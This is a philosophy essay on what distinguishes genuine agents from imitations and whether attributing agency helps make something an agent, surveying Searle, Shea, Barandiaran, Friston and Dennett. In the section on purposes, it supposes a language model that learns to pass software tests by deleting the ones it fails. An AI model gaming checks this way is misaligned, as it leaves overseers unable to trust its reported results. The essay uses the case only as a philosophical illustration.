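# Telling Genuine Agents from Imitations, and Whether Attribution Helps Make an Agent

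## Agents, imitations and the question about attribution

An agent, as philosophers use the word, is something that acts. A person acts when they walk downstairs but not when they fall, and a stone rolling down a hill does not act either. People describe adults, babies, dogs, insects, companies and computer programs as wanting, trying and choosing, and often treat them accordingly. To attribute agency to something (many philosophers write "ascribe") is to judge, describe or treat it as an agent, or as having particular beliefs, desires or intentions. Philosophers disagree about whether such attributions report something that would hold anyway, as a statement of someone's height does, or are part of what makes something an agent. If attribution does help make something an agent, it becomes hard to say how a real agent differs from an imitation.

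A toddler reaches for a cup, finds it too far away, and climbs onto a chair to get it. A rat in a cage presses a lever, and a food pellet drops into a tray. A thermostat turns the heating on when a room gets cold and off when it gets warm. A puppet nods, waves and answers questions while an operator in another room controls it by radio. A language model, a program trained on a great deal of text to produce more text, is asked to fix some faulty software. It opens the files, makes a change, runs the tests, and tries something else when the tests fail.

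All five seem to be pursuing something, but most people would hesitate to call them all agents. The puppet differs from the others because an agent in the next room is certainly controlling it. The philosopher Christopher Peacocke devised a version in which no person is in control. As Byrne recounts it in *Interpretivism*, a computer on Mars runs a human body that has no brain, using a vast but finite list of what a typical human would do given any past history and present stimulation. The body behaves in all circumstances exactly as a person would. Peacocke concluded that it has no beliefs or desires, which Byrne finds debatable.

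### Minimal and demanding notions of an agent

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* traces the standard conception of agency to the work of Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson in the 1950s and 1960s. On this conception, a being is an agent if it can act intentionally, and acting intentionally is closely tied to acting for a reason. Anscombe and the early Davidson modelled a reason on an argument with two premises, the agent's goal and the agent's view of how to reach it. Ferrero's *An Introduction to the Philosophy of Agency* gives the example of someone reaching for a glass of water. The desire to quench a thirst and the belief that the glass is within reach together make sense of the movement, and neither would do so alone. Similarly, the toddler climbs because she wants the cup and believes she can reach it from the chair.

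Most philosophers of action add that the desire and the belief (and, in many later versions, a separate intention) must cause the movement in the right way. Davidson's example of a climber shows why causation alone is not enough. The climber wants to be rid of the weight of a man hanging on his rope and intends to loosen his grip, but the intention unnerves him so much that his grip loosens involuntarily. He did not let go intentionally, even though his own mental states caused the movement.

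Wong (2025), in *Interrogating artificial agency*, separates the question of whether a piece of behaviour is an action from the question of whether the thing behaving is an agent at all. Philosophers have mostly asked about actions because they have mostly studied healthy adults, whose agency nobody doubts. Wong argues that with an infant, an animal or a machine, one has to ask first whether it is an agent.

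Beliefs and desires may already be too much to require. Ferrero describes some outward signs that an agent is pursuing a goal: it moves in ways that bring the goal closer, adjusts when something gets in the way, and stops once it has reached the goal. A thermostat does all of this. If someone opens a window, it runs the heating for longer. But a marble released inside a bowl also ends up at the bottom wherever it starts, and Ferrero suggests that a proper notion of purpose might have to exclude physical systems that merely tend towards an equilibrium. Ferrero leaves open whether we can draw that line from behaviour alone or must look for an inner representation of the goal.

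Philosophers disagree about what minimal agency requires. Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, counts a system as minimally goal-directed if it seeks out certain states in many kinds of situation and maintains them despite disturbance, so that crediting it with goals helps to predict, understand or control what it does. This definition includes bacteria and chess programs. It excludes tables and also pocket calculators, since supposing that a calculator wants the right answer doesn't help anyone predict what it does. Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues, whose account the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, instead require an agent to be a unified thing, distinct from its surroundings, that regulates its exchanges with them to keep itself in existence. Their account includes bacteria, which have a metabolism to maintain, but excludes artificial systems.

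The rat's lever press can look exactly the same whether it comes from what Dung calls goal-directed control or from habitual control. In goal-directed control, an animal represents how good an outcome is and, separately, which actions lead to it, and uses both to work out what each action is worth. For instance, the expected value of pressing the lever would be the probability that pressing brings food multiplied by the value of the food. In habitual control, the animal has only learned that pressing is a good thing to do in this cage, and the process need not involve the food at all.

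Ferrero calls the most demanding kind of agency full-blooded agency, and ordinary adults are the model for it. Full-blooded agents can give reasons for what they do, change course when the reasons turn out to be bad, and answer to other people for the result. Ferrero says that a dog that chases you may have a reason to, but it does not grasp the reason as a reason, and there would be no point in asking it for a justification. As Wong summarizes Anscombe's criterion, people act intentionally if and only if they could themselves say why they are doing what they do. A toddler who cannot yet talk would have trouble meeting this criterion. One can conclude that the toddler does not act or, more plausibly, that the criterion describes only one sophisticated kind of agency.

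Jeff Sebo's division into minimal, intentional and rational agency roughly ranks these notions from lowest to highest. *Comparative Perspectives on Agency* (Facal, 2026) reports it from a symposium of philosophers and AI researchers held in May 2026. The language model does not fit this ranking well. It can produce a fluent reason for every change it made to the software, which is at least the outward form of rational agency, but it has no metabolism and so lacks even minimal agency as Barandiaran defines it. The speakers at the symposium were similarly divided. Barandiaran called current AI a form of intelligence without agency. Anandi Hattiangadi denied that language models have beliefs, desires or intentions of any kind. Dominic Martin required only some representation of the world, some goals or preferences, and the capacity to act in light of both, and suggested that the threshold may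 be lower than people often assume.

Most of these philosophers could accept a minimal definition on which an agent is something whose goals, together with information about how to reach them, guide its behaviour. They disagree about what else agency requires. An imitation shows the outward signs of agency but lacks whatever, on the view under discussion, makes something an agent. It need not deceive anybody or be designed to. What counts as an imitation depends on the view, so a chess program is a minimal agent by Dung's criterion but an imitation by Barandiaran's.

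### Four roles for attribution

Suppose the toddler's father watches her climb and says she wants the cup. There are four ways his remark might be related to her wanting it.

It might be evidence. He knows her well and is usually right about such things, so someone who cannot see the child could rely on his word. A thermometer reading is evidence of a fever in the same way. The patient's temperature is the same whether or not anyone takes it, and a broken thermometer changes only the reading. David Brink and Dana Nelkin, whom Shoemaker (2017) quotes as opponents in *Response-Dependent Responsibility*, take this view of a related matter, moral responsibility. They treat resentment and indignation as evidence about when to hold people responsible, not as part of what makes people responsible.

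Attributing agency to something might help cause it to become an agent. A father who treats reaching as asking will hand over the cup, and the child may in time learn to ask. Encouragement works the same way. A girl whose teachers tell her she can sing may practise more and become a good singer partly because of what they said. But their praise is not part of her skill, because she would sing as well if she had practised as hard without it. The Stanford Encyclopedia, following the philosopher Andrea Westlund, draws the same distinction about autonomy. Most traditional accounts can accept that people need relationships with others to become self-governing, but the claim that such relationships are part of self-government is contentious.

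The contentious claims are about what is constitutive. Something is constitutive of a fact if it is part of what makes that fact true, rather than just evidence for it or a cause of it. Attribution might be constitutive of agency in two ways.

One way is through possible attribution, where what matters is whether someone could correctly attribute the desire to the child, even if nobody ever does. Being funny seems to work like this. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Humour* (1998) finds it plausible to define the humorous as what is disposed to elicit mirth in appropriate people who are aware of it. On this definition, a joke in an unopened letter can be funny although nobody has laughed at it, but it makes little sense to call a joke funny if it could not amuse any suitable audience. Shoemaker prefers to define the funny as whatever merits amusement, since people readily insist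 that a comedian who amuses large crowds is not funny.

The other is through actual attribution, where people do treat the child as someone who wants things, and their doing so is part of what makes her an agent. Legal tender is similar. *John Searle's ontology of money, and its critics* sets out the philosopher's theory that a piece of paper counts as money because people collectively recognise it as money. When a state withdraws a banknote and people stop accepting it, the note is no longer money, though its paper and ink haven't changed. People can recognise a kind of note without recognising each one individually, so a note that slips behind a cabinet at the printing works may be money although nobody has ever spent it.

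One attribution can play several of these roles at once. Laughter, for example, is evidence that a joke is funny even if being funny consists in meriting laughter. So evidence that attribution plays one role seldom settles whether it plays another. If psychologists found that infants develop faster when their parents treat them as having intentions, they would have shown that attribution is a cause of agency, but not whether it is also constitutive of agency.

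### The apparent circle

People correct their attributions all the time. Briegel and Müller (2015), in *A Chance for Attributable Agency*, consider a cat that touches a book, which then falls off the table. Normally one would put the fall down to the cat, but not if someone had pushed her against the book. Likewise, a visitor who has been chatting with the puppet will stop crediting it with opinions on meeting the operator. Corrections like these seem to require something for the attribution to get right or wrong. That makes trouble for anyone who gives attribution a constitutive role:

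1. An imitation is something that people wrongly take, or could wrongly take, for an agent.
2. To take a thing wrongly for an agent is to go against some standard that settles which things are agents.
3. If attribution is part of what makes something an agent, then that standard consists, at least in part, of attribution.
4. By such a standard, anything that people take for an agent is one, because they take it for one.
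5. So nobody can wrongly take anything for an agent, and there are no imitations.

Much depends on the move from step 3 to step 4, since attribution could be part of a standard without being all of it. But the worry is serious, and versions of it appear in several debates. Mölder, in *Belief*, reports Krzysztof Posłajko's version, which is that if ordinary people's interpretations make it the case that someone believes something, "there is no room for error". John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza raise a similar complaint about responsibility, which Shoemaker discusses. They say that if people in some society did not hold women and minorities responsible for what they do, those people would simply be mistaken. A theory on which their practice made itself correct would be badly wrong.

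Possible attribution has the advantage of not depending on who happens to be watching. But it concerns what someone could *correctly* attribute, and "correctly" needs explaining. If it just means "truly", then, as Byrne points out, following Crispin Wright, every concept would depend on judgement in the same trivial way. A boulder is something that a person who judged truly about boulders would judge to be a boulder, but nobody infers from this that judgement helps make boulders. An informative account has to explain what makes an attribution correct without assuming that the thing is an agent.

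There are three main positions. Realists about agency reject the supposition in step 3, because they hold that facts about the thing itself settle whether it is an agent, whatever anyone would attribute to it. Interpretivists hold that having beliefs, desires and intentions consists in being correctly interpretable as having them. Daniel Dennett, an interpretivist, calls the strategy of predicting a thing by treating it as a rational agent the "intentional stance". Curry (2021) writes in *Interpretivism without judgement-dependence* that to believe something is "to be aptly interpretable as believing" it. Defenders of the social-practice view, which draws on Peter Strawson's discussion of responsibility in "Freedom and Resentment", hold that whether something is an agent depends at least partly on whether others actually treat it as an agent, address it as one or hold it responsible as one.

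## The view that agency is a fact about the thing itself

Realists can explain imitations simply. A visitor who credits the radio-controlled puppet with opinions is wrong about the puppet, just as someone who bites into a wax apple is wrong about the apple. People also make the opposite mistake. If doctors believe a paralysed patient is unaware of her surroundings, they will stop crediting her with wishes, but she may still have them.

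Agents also seem to be much older than attributions of agency. Chai and Railton (2026), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, point out that agency could evolve only if the earliest agents could already solve the problems of surviving and reproducing where they lived. Bacteria were finding food for billions of years before anything existed that could credit them with looking for it. Chai and Railton contrast a sponge larva, which swims towards light, dodges threats and finds a place on a reef to anchor, with a grain of sand in a current. The two might follow similar paths through the water, but only the larva uses outside information and its own resources to get somewhere.

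This is a serious problem for anyone who thinks agency requires actual attribution, but much less of one for interpretivists. They can say that the first bacteria were agents because a suitable interpreter could have described them correctly, just as a joke in an unopened letter can be funny.

Another argument is that only agents can judge, describe or treat something as an agent, so there must be an agent before there can be any attributions. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde give a version of this argument in *Defining Agency* (2009), drawing on the philosopher Hans Jonas. A table, a pen and a lamp make up a "workplace" only because somebody finds it useful to group them together. If an agent, too, were a single thing only because an observer had marked it off from its surroundings, then that observer, also an agent, would need a second observer to mark it off, and so on without end. Barandiaran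 and colleagues conclude that an agent must be able to mark itself off.

Money avoids this regress, because the people who recognise banknotes are not banknotes. Perhaps two people could make each other agents, with neither coming first, but a defender of the social-practice view would have to explain how. Barandiaran and colleagues allow that an agent may need a community of other agents to develop. That gives those agents a causal role, like that of teachers who encourage a singer, and realists have no reason to deny it.

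### Intrinsic, derived and as-if intentionality

Philosophers use the word "intentionality" for the way mental states are about things or directed at them. A desire for a beer is about beer, and a fear of dogs is about dogs. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), Searle uses three sentences about thirst to distinguish real intentionality from its imitations.

Searle compares three sentences. The first is "I am now thirsty". When this is true, it is made true by the speaker's feeling of thirst, which involves a desire to drink. Searle calls this intrinsic intentionality. The second is "My lawn is thirsty". The lawn is in a condition in which a person would be thirsty, so the speaker describes it figuratively, as if it were thirsty. Searle insists that this "as-if intentionality" is not a kind of intentionality. The third is a statement that a certain French sentence means "I am very thirsty".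 This is literally true, but the same French words could have meant something else, or nothing. Their meaning is real but derived, because it comes from the people who use the language.

On this account, the thermostat that "perceives" a drop in temperature has only as-if intentionality. The puppet's remarks really mean something, but they get their meaning from the operator and other speakers of the language.

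By "intrinsic" Searle means the real thing, as opposed to something that resembles it or that owes its meaning to somebody's use of it. The word can also mean "not relational", as when we say that the moon has its mass intrinsically but is a satellite only in relation to the earth. Searle says that his distinction doesn't depend on this second sense, so he isn't denying that thoughts involve relations to things outside the head.

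His argument for the distinction goes like this:

1. Suppose that there is no difference between having beliefs and desires and behaving as if one had them.
2. Everything in the universe follows laws of nature, so everything behaves with some regularity.
3. Whatever behaves regularly behaves as if it were following a rule or trying to do something. A dropped stone behaves as if it wanted to reach the centre of the earth and were following the rule s = ½gt², which gives the distance it falls in time t.
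4. So the stone has desires, and so does everything else.

Searle finds this conclusion absurd, and so rejects the supposition in step 1.

I think most interpretivists would find it absurd too, and would object to step 3.

They can say that crediting the stone with a desire adds nothing to the formula's prediction, whereas crediting the toddler with a desire for the cup helps a great deal in predicting what the toddler will do. So Searle has shown that we need some line between stones and toddlers, but not that it must be the line between intrinsic and as-if intentionality.

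Searle also leaves it rather unclear what the real thing consists in. He says that humans and certain other animals have it as part of their biological nature, and that behaviour is neither necessary nor sufficient for it. We can reasonably credit a dog with thirst because a causal structure like ours produces its behaviour. But Searle allows that having such a structure is only a sufficient condition for attribution, so it doesn't help us decide about a creature or machine built very differently. He thinks we may not be sure what to say even about grasshoppers and fleas.

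Language models are one hard case for derived intentionality. Sprevak and Fallon, in *Intro to the Symposium*, report Raphael Millière and Dimitri Coelho Mollo's argument that the representations inside these models have intrinsic content, beyond what interpreters and social conventions supply. To assess a claim like that, a realist needs to say which fact about a thing makes it an agent.

### Purposes of one's own

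One suggestion is that an agent acts on its own behalf. The researcher Matthew Egbert says in the University of Auckland's *Could AI develop goals of its own?* (2026) that even the simplest bacteria do this in a way that AI does not. The philosopher Nicholas Shea has tried to explain the difference in a paper for *Mind & Language*, which he summarises in *AI systems do not (yet) have purposes of their own* (2026).

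Shea distinguishes things that have purposes from things that only have effects, such as rocks and glaciers. Organisms and AI agents both have purposes, so Shea does not put a language model in the same class as Searle's lawn. But he thinks their purposes are of fundamentally different kinds, since people impose purposes on current AI agents from outside, while living things have purposes of their own. In nature, Shea says, purposes arise in synergy with goal-directed behaviour, and current AI systems lack this synergy.

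Shea's earlier account of mental representation suggests how such a synergy might work. According to the philosopher Robert Rupert, that account depends on behaviour that has become stable because it succeeds. For example, a thrush that smashes snails against a stone gets food that keeps it alive, and this success makes it more likely that the thrush and its descendants will keep smashing snails. The results of the behaviour therefore help to explain why the thrush is still there and why it smashes snails.

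But training also stabilises whatever succeeds. If engineers reward a model when the software it writes passes their tests, the model will do more of whatever makes the tests pass. The difference between the model and the thrush is presumably where the standard of success comes from. The engineers chose the tests, but nobody had to decide that food would be good for the thrush.

Now suppose the model learns to pass the tests by deleting the ones it fails, which nobody wanted it to do. Shea holds that current systems like this one lack purposes of their own, even when they pursue goals their makers did not intend. Similarly, a thermostat with a misprinted dial may keep a room at 30 degrees when everyone wanted 20, but it isn't heating the room for its own sake.

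Shea thinks AI systems could acquire purposes of their own without being made of living tissue, and he sees "tiny hints" of this already. If the thrush is a good guide, this would happen when a system's success in reaching its goals, by a standard nobody had set for it, helped to keep both the system and those goals going. Shea adds that people can choose whether to build such systems or to build more and more powerful tools instead, leaving living things as the only source of purpose.

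This proposal handles the thermostat well but has more trouble with a sheepdog. Breeders selected its ancestors for herding, and a shepherd trained it and decides what counts as herding properly. If an outside origin were enough to make a purpose imposed, herding would not be the dog's own purpose, however keen it was to get to the sheep. The natural reply is that the shepherd built on things the dog already wanted, such as food and company. That seems right, but it means we can't tell whose purpose something is just by asking who put it there.

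An exact copy of the thrush, assembled a moment ago, raises a different problem. Rupert observes that on Shea's earlier account, a creature too new to have any stabilised behaviour does not yet represent anything. If purposes work the same way, the copy would have no purposes, even though it would go after snails exactly as the original does. Some philosophers will take this as a false negative, while others will accept it and say that whether something is an agent depends partly on its past.

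Shea still describes AI systems as agents, so he is using the criterion to distinguish two sorts of agent rather than agents from imitations. Chai and Railton agree that humans currently set most of the goals of AI systems, while the systems work out sub-goals and plans. They nonetheless think that even a robot vacuum cleaner has some claim to be an agent if it learns a map of the room and adjusts its cleaning to the dust. Someone who thinks agency requires purposes of one's own would have to call the vacuum cleaner an imitation.

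### Keeping oneself in existence

Barandiaran and colleagues explain where an agent's own standards might come from. They start from a rough description of an agent as a system that does something by itself, according to certain goals or norms, in a particular environment, and draw three conditions from it.

The first condition is individuality, which means the system must mark itself off from its surroundings. Gas in a bottle fails because only the bottle holds it together.

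The second requirement, which they call interactional asymmetry, is that the system must be an active source of what passes between it and its environment. This is hard to define. An agent doesn't always supply the energy for what it does, since a gliding bird gets most of its energy from the wind. It is also hard to rely on a statistical pattern in which changes in the agent come before changes in the environment, because a person diving off a cliff and a person falling off it go through almost the same motions, apart from a split second at the start.

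Barandiaran and colleagues therefore appeal to the agent's control over the conditions of the interaction. Let S be the state of the agent, E the state of the environment, and Q the set of conditions that govern how they affect each other. In slightly simplified notation:

- dS/dt = F(S, E; Q)
- dE/dt = G(S, E; Q)
- Δp = H(S), where p is one of the conditions in Q

The first two equations are symmetrical, since the agent and the environment each affect how the other changes. The third is asymmetrical because, for some period, the agent's state changes one of the conditions under which the two interact. The diver's muscles take her from standing on solid ground to falling freely, and gravity then pulls her down.

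The third condition is normativity, which means that the system must regulate the interaction according to a norm of its own. The tremors of someone with Parkinson's disease come from the person's own body, but they don't serve any of the person's goals. A planet has no norm, since it can't fail to obey the law of gravity. The system must also do the regulating itself. When a cat warms her kitten, the kitten's body sets the right temperature, but the mother is acting.

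Under the full definition, an agent is a network of processes in which each process helps to keep others going and would run down on its own. The network depends on conditions in its environment, and it adjusts its interactions with that environment in ways that help to maintain some of its processes. The definition applies to particular interactions, so the same person can be an agent when she walks but not when she trembles.

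A bacterium swimming towards food meets all three conditions. Its chemical reactions produce the membrane that encloses them, and the membrane lets the reactions continue, so the bacterium separates itself from the surrounding water. It swims by rotating thin filaments called flagella. The bacterium changes how often they switch direction as the concentration of food rises or falls, and so tends to end up where there is more food. It needs no map, since it registers only a signal that gets stronger or weaker. Because food keeps the reactions going, some places are better than others for the bacterium, whatever an observer might think of them. But the bacterium is not acting when water simply seeps through its membrane, even if the water does it good.

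The general idea in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (Barandiaran, 2025) is that agents have goals where other physical systems have equilibria. This gives a reason to exclude a marble that settles at the bottom of a bowl. It also excludes thermostats, which do nothing to maintain themselves, and most robots, whose standards of success come from their designers. It does not exclude everything artificial. Barandiaran and colleagues allow that the network might consist of patterns of brain activity or social habits. Tomczyk's *I Act Therefore I Live?* argues that groups and systems of humans and machines can count as agents under this approach.

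Some people will object that the definition is too broad. A very simple cell that pumps charged particles across its membrane to keep itself intact would qualify, even though it has no nervous system and nothing like a thought. *Biological agency* goes further and argues that the idea of an agency that physiology, development and natural selection cannot explain is theoretically unsound. But a realist can hold that agency is a fact about organisms without claiming that it cannot be explained in these ways, just as digestion is a fact about animals even though chemistry explains it. The criticism applies more strongly to Fulda's *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, which requires agency to be indispensable to explanation.

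The definition may also leave out too much. In the late 1950s, the biologist David Rogers filmed a human immune cell chasing a bacterium among red blood cells. The cell follows the zigzagging bacterium for some time, then catches and eats it (John Templeton Foundation, 2023). It looks very much like an agent. Yet immune cells of this kind are short-lived and often die soon after eating a bacterium, so the chase probably does not help to maintain the cell. It helps to maintain the body, which suggests that the body is the agent and the cell is a part of it.

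A hunger striker raises a similar problem on a larger scale, since she deliberately undermines her own metabolism. Barandiaran and colleagues can reply that some norms belong to psychological or cultural forms of life that also sustain themselves, and that the strike may maintain her commitment to a cause. This reply is plausible, but it makes the definition harder to apply. If commitments and habits can count as self-maintaining networks, it is less obvious why a machine could not have them too.

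### Modelling what would happen

Other realists look for the difference in how a system chooses what to do. Davoody Beni (2026), in *Agency as a functional kind*, proposes that the essential property of an agent is the ability to make counterfactual models of the outcomes of its actions. An agent can represent what would happen if it did one thing or another. The toddler has such a model if she can represent, before she moves, that she wouldn't reach the cup by stretching but would by climbing.

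The proposal draws on the free energy principle, a mathematical framework associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston that describes organisms as keeping themselves in states that are unsurprising for creatures of their kind. The surprise of a sensory outcome o is −log p(o), where p(o) is the probability of that outcome for the creature. Corcoran, Pezzulo and Hohwy (2020), in *From allostatic agents to counterfactual cognisers*, give the example of a fish on dry land, a very surprising state for a fish but not for a land animal. A creature can't calculate surprise directly, because it would need to know everything about the causes of its sensations. But it can keep surprise low by reducing its variational free energy, a quantity that is never lower than the surprise.

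Beni and Friston (2024), in *Carving teleology at its joints*, point out that we can describe many things in this way, including evolution, without supposing that they have aims as people do. They think the important difference is between reducing free energy now and reducing the free energy expected to result from an action. The second requires a model of the future in which different actions lead to different outcomes. On this view, systems with such a model, which include people but not the weather, can have goals, in the sense of future states that they intend and may never reach.

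The proposal excludes the thermostat, which responds to the present temperature and does not compare what would happen with the heating on and off. It probably also excludes the bacterium. Corcoran and colleagues propose a similar test for cognition, meant to exclude creatures that merely adjust to their surroundings, however well. If we used their test for agency, the clearest example of an agent in *Defining Agency* would no longer be one. Beni and Friston, by contrast, say they don't regard simpler kinds of goal-directedness as counterfeit.

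A chess program, on the other hand, works out the consequences of several possible moves before making one, so it seems to literally model the outcomes of its actions. Davoody Beni means the definition to cover artificial agents, so this result may be welcome, but anyone who thinks an agent must have something at stake will call it a false positive.

Another question is whether the systems really contain these models. Corcoran and colleagues note that a system may behave as though it were minimising free energy without doing any such calculation. They leave open whether the principle describes what goes on inside organisms or is a useful way of predicting them, like Dennett's intentional stance. If the model exists only in the scientist's description, then being an agent means being usefully describable in a certain way, which is close to interpretivism. A realist therefore needs evidence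 of states inside the system that stand for possible outcomes and affect what it does.

A system with excellent inner models might still keep undermining its own goals. In *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose*, Shea describes a guest at a buffet who wants to eat a lot and also wants his friends to think well of him. If he weighed these goals differently from one minute to the next, he would do badly at both. Interpretivists don't need a special rule against this, because they attribute goals based on a coherent pattern in behaviour. Realists about representation usually identify representations one at a time, so their account doesn't guarantee that the representations fit together. Shea argues that realists should therefore also require agents to have ways of keeping their representations consistent and their behaviour reasonably unified.

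He treats unity as a matter of degree, which seems wise, since people are often inconsistent and someone torn between drinking and staying sober is still an agent. Unity is also not enough by itself, since a thermostat hardly ever works against itself, but only because it has so few ways to be inconsistent.

### Clear cases and natural kinds

These proposals classify bacteria, chess programs and robot vacuum cleaners differently. Philosophers choose between them by asking which one gives the right answer in cases that seem clear. Barandiaran and colleagues say that they argue from the common usage of words such as "action", and they exclude tremors because people do not ordinarily count them as actions. Searle begins with his own thirst and takes it for granted that other people and dogs have minds. A commentator on his article *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980) complained that Searle attributes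 mental states to himself, other people and various domestic animals without explaining what they have in common.

Realists seem to rely on attributions after all, because they decide what an agent is by looking at things people already treat as agents. If realists had started with different examples, they might have arrived at a different theory, and it is hard to see what would have made that theory wrong.

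Realists can reply by comparing agency with gold. In the 1970s, Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam argued that words like "gold" and "water" get their meaning partly from samples. People pointed to some yellow metal and used "gold" for whatever was the same kind of stuff, without knowing what made it the same kind. Chemists later found that gold is the element with 79 protons in each atom, so people could throw out any of their own samples that turned out to be iron pyrites. Something can also belong to a kind without looking like the samples, as steam is water although it looks nothing like a lake.

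People chose the samples of gold, but gold would have 79 protons even if nobody had ever chosen any. Similarly, toddlers and dogs might serve as samples of agents, and stones and clouds as samples of non-agents. Researchers could then look for whatever explains the difference. They might find that bacteria are agents, or that one of the supposed agents in the sample is an imitation. Prior attributions would help them find the kind, but would not be part of what makes anything an agent. Beni and Friston have something like this in mind when they compare their project with the way chemists classify the elements.

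This is a good reply to the charge that relying on examples makes agency depend on attribution. But it works only if the samples have one important thing in common, and sometimes they don't. People used the word "jade" for what turned out to be two different minerals, and agency could be like that. Healthy adults maintain themselves, have purposes of their own and model the outcomes of their actions, so they fit all of the proposals. A bacterium has the first two features but apparently not the third, while a chess program seems to have only the third. We can't learn which feature matters by looking at more healthy adults, since they have all three.

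*Agency is not a natural kind* raises a related doubt. On its account, a natural kind reflects how the world is rather than our particular interests, and has either a clear boundary or a clear property that things possess to some extent. The author doesn't think agency is a natural kind in this sense.

Some realists answer that agency is a functional kind, meaning that its members share how they work rather than what they are made of. Clocks are an example, since a clock can contain springs, quartz or falling water. Davoody Beni thinks that one property explains the others, which would make agency a kind fairly similar to gold. Chai and Railton instead list seven capacities: representing the world, pursuing goals, forming expectations about the value of actions, making decisions, planning, learning, and doing all of this without outside control. Each comes in degrees, and together they allow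 a system to pursue a goal over time and in changing circumstances. A sponge larva ranks low on these measures and a human ranks high.

If Chai and Railton are right, there may be no fact about exactly where agency begins. This is less damaging to realism than it sounds, because deciding how tall someone must be to count as tall doesn't change anyone's height. Similarly, we might have some choice about whether to call a larva an agent, but that choice wouldn't change what the larva can do.

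However, if we follow the comparison with gold, we look for whatever the clear cases of agency have in common, and that may not be something inside them. Toddlers, dogs and adults are made differently and work differently in many ways, but we can predict all of them by supposing that they want things and have beliefs about how to get them. An interpretivist can say that being predictable in this way is what they have in common.

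## The view that an agent is whatever can be interpreted as one

Daniel Dennett argued that being predictable in this way is enough to make something an agent. He mostly wrote about believers, but the argument covers agents too, because taking the intentional stance towards something means treating it as a rational agent.

### Three ways to predict a chess computer

Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, asks how someone playing chess against a computer could predict its next move.

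A player could predict the machine's reply from what Dennett calls the physical stance, by finding out the state of every component and using the laws of nature to trace the effects of typing in a move. This would work in principle, but nobody could finish the calculation. People mostly use the physical stance when something is broken. Predicting that an unplugged computer won't reply, for example, takes very little physics.

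From the design stance, the player ignores the physical details and assumes that every part works as designed. Someone who knew the program could predict the computer's move by following the instructions step by step. The prediction would be wrong if a component had failed. Following the instructions would also take far too long, and Dennett noted that the best chess computers had already become too complex for their own designers to predict in this way.

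From the intentional stance, the player asks what the computer ought to do, given its goals of giving checkmate, winning pieces and protecting its own, and its information about where all the pieces are. If taking a knight would lead to the loss of a rook, the player predicts that the computer will not take the knight. This prediction can fail if the machine breaks down. It can also fail if the machine works as designed but the program plays badly, because the player has assumed that it chooses good moves. However, the player can make the prediction without knowing anything about the circuits or the code.

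The same person can take all three stances towards one machine, as its repairer, its programmer and its opponent. We also take the intentional stance towards animals. If a mouse can see a cat at one hole and cheese at another, we know it will go towards the cheese, even if we have never studied how mice learn mazes.

In 1971 Dennett claimed only that we can predict such systems by ascribing beliefs and desires to them, not that they really have any. In *True Believers* (1981), he made the much stronger claim that anything whose behaviour we can predict reliably and extensively from the intentional stance is a believer in the fullest sense. On this view, to believe that there is milk in the fridge is to be a system of this kind whose most predictive interpretation includes that belief.

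Dennett's basic rule for using the stance is to attribute the beliefs and desires that a thing ought to have. It ought to believe the truths that its experience has made available and that matter to its interests, and it ought to want what is good for it, such as food and safety. Attributing a false belief requires a special explanation, which will consist mostly of true beliefs. For example, a man may wrongly believe that there is a snake on a barstool because he rightly believes that he is sitting near the barstool and that he seems to see a snake on it.

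### Lecterns, thermostats and Martians

This view may seem to count too many things as agents. Dennett told his audience that even the lectern in the lecture room could be interpreted as a perfectly rational agent. If we suppose that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to remain there, then its staying still is rational.

Dennett answers that the stance doesn't help us predict what the lectern will do. We already knew that it would stay where it was, and he made up a belief and a desire to fit.

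A thermostat is harder to rule out as an agent, because someone who knows nothing about wiring can predict what it will do by supposing that it wants the room to be at 20 degrees and believes the room is colder than that. Dennett accepts that it has beliefs of a sort, but very minimal ones, since it has no concept of heat or of a boiler. Engineers could attach the same device to a water tank or a train, and it would regulate the water level or the speed without any change to its inner mechanism.

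Suppose the engineers keep adding to the device. They give it a camera that can recognise shivering people, a microphone so people can tell it how cold they are, and enough geography to conclude that it is probably somewhere cold if it is in Winnipeg in December. They let it choose the fuel and buy it from the cheapest reliable dealer. With each addition, its inner states have more connections with the world and with one another. The device becomes harder to move to a different job, because its sensors would register the change. It also becomes easier to say what its beliefs are about. Eventually it has beliefs about heat and about this particular room. Dennett thinks real belief does not begin at any one point in this series, and that people are much further along it.

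Dennett's definition mentions only behaviour, but it is hard to satisfy to any great degree, because in practice nothing could behave as flexibly as a person without very complicated inner workings. Many realists would look for the right inner states first and conclude from them that the thing is an agent. Dennett instead starts by finding that the intentional stance works on something, and then tries to interpret some of its inner states as representations. They are representations because of their role in guiding its behaviour.

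What Dennett says about the lectern has a problem, though. An engineer who fully understands a thermostat gains nothing by crediting it with beliefs. If that disqualified the thermostat, whether something was a believer would depend on who was looking. The philosopher Robert Nozick pressed this objection by imagining Martians who know enough physics to predict everything people do by tracking particles. They would gain nothing by crediting us with beliefs, so it seems to follow that, from their point of view, we have none.

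Dennett replied that the Martians would be missing something. Suppose they watch a stockbroker order 500 shares in General Motors, and predict every movement of his fingers as he dials and every vibration of his vocal cords. He or somebody else could have placed the same order with countless other movements, and the effect on the market would have been the same. The Martians can calculate the result in each case, but unless they see that these are all ways of ordering the shares, they miss what the cases have in common.

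In another version, a Martian and a human compete to predict what will happen after Mrs Gardner answers her telephone. She asks her husband, who is bringing his boss home within the hour, to pick up a bottle of wine and drive carefully. The human predicts that a car will soon stop outside and two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction, but has to calculate the whole journey, including the braking that prevents a collision five miles away. He would be unable to explain how the human succeeded without these calculations.

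Dennett admits that the story has a flaw, since a Martian who competes with a human already treats the human as someone with beliefs and desires. But he thinks that any being that observes, predicts and communicates must take the intentional stance towards itself and those it talks to. He concludes that we can choose whether to take the stance, but that whether it would succeed is an objective fact.

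But the Martians can predict just as much without considering beliefs, so Dennett can't argue that the pattern is real because it lets people predict what they otherwise couldn't. He needs an account of patterns that doesn't depend on what a particular observer can do.

### What makes a pattern real

Dennett (1991) uses six small pictures in *Real Patterns*, each made of ten rows of ninety dots. A program printed ten black dots, then ten white ones, and so on along every row, to produce five black bars. It also added varying amounts of random noise. In one picture the bars are almost perfect. In others they are speckled but easy to see, and in one the noise hides them completely.

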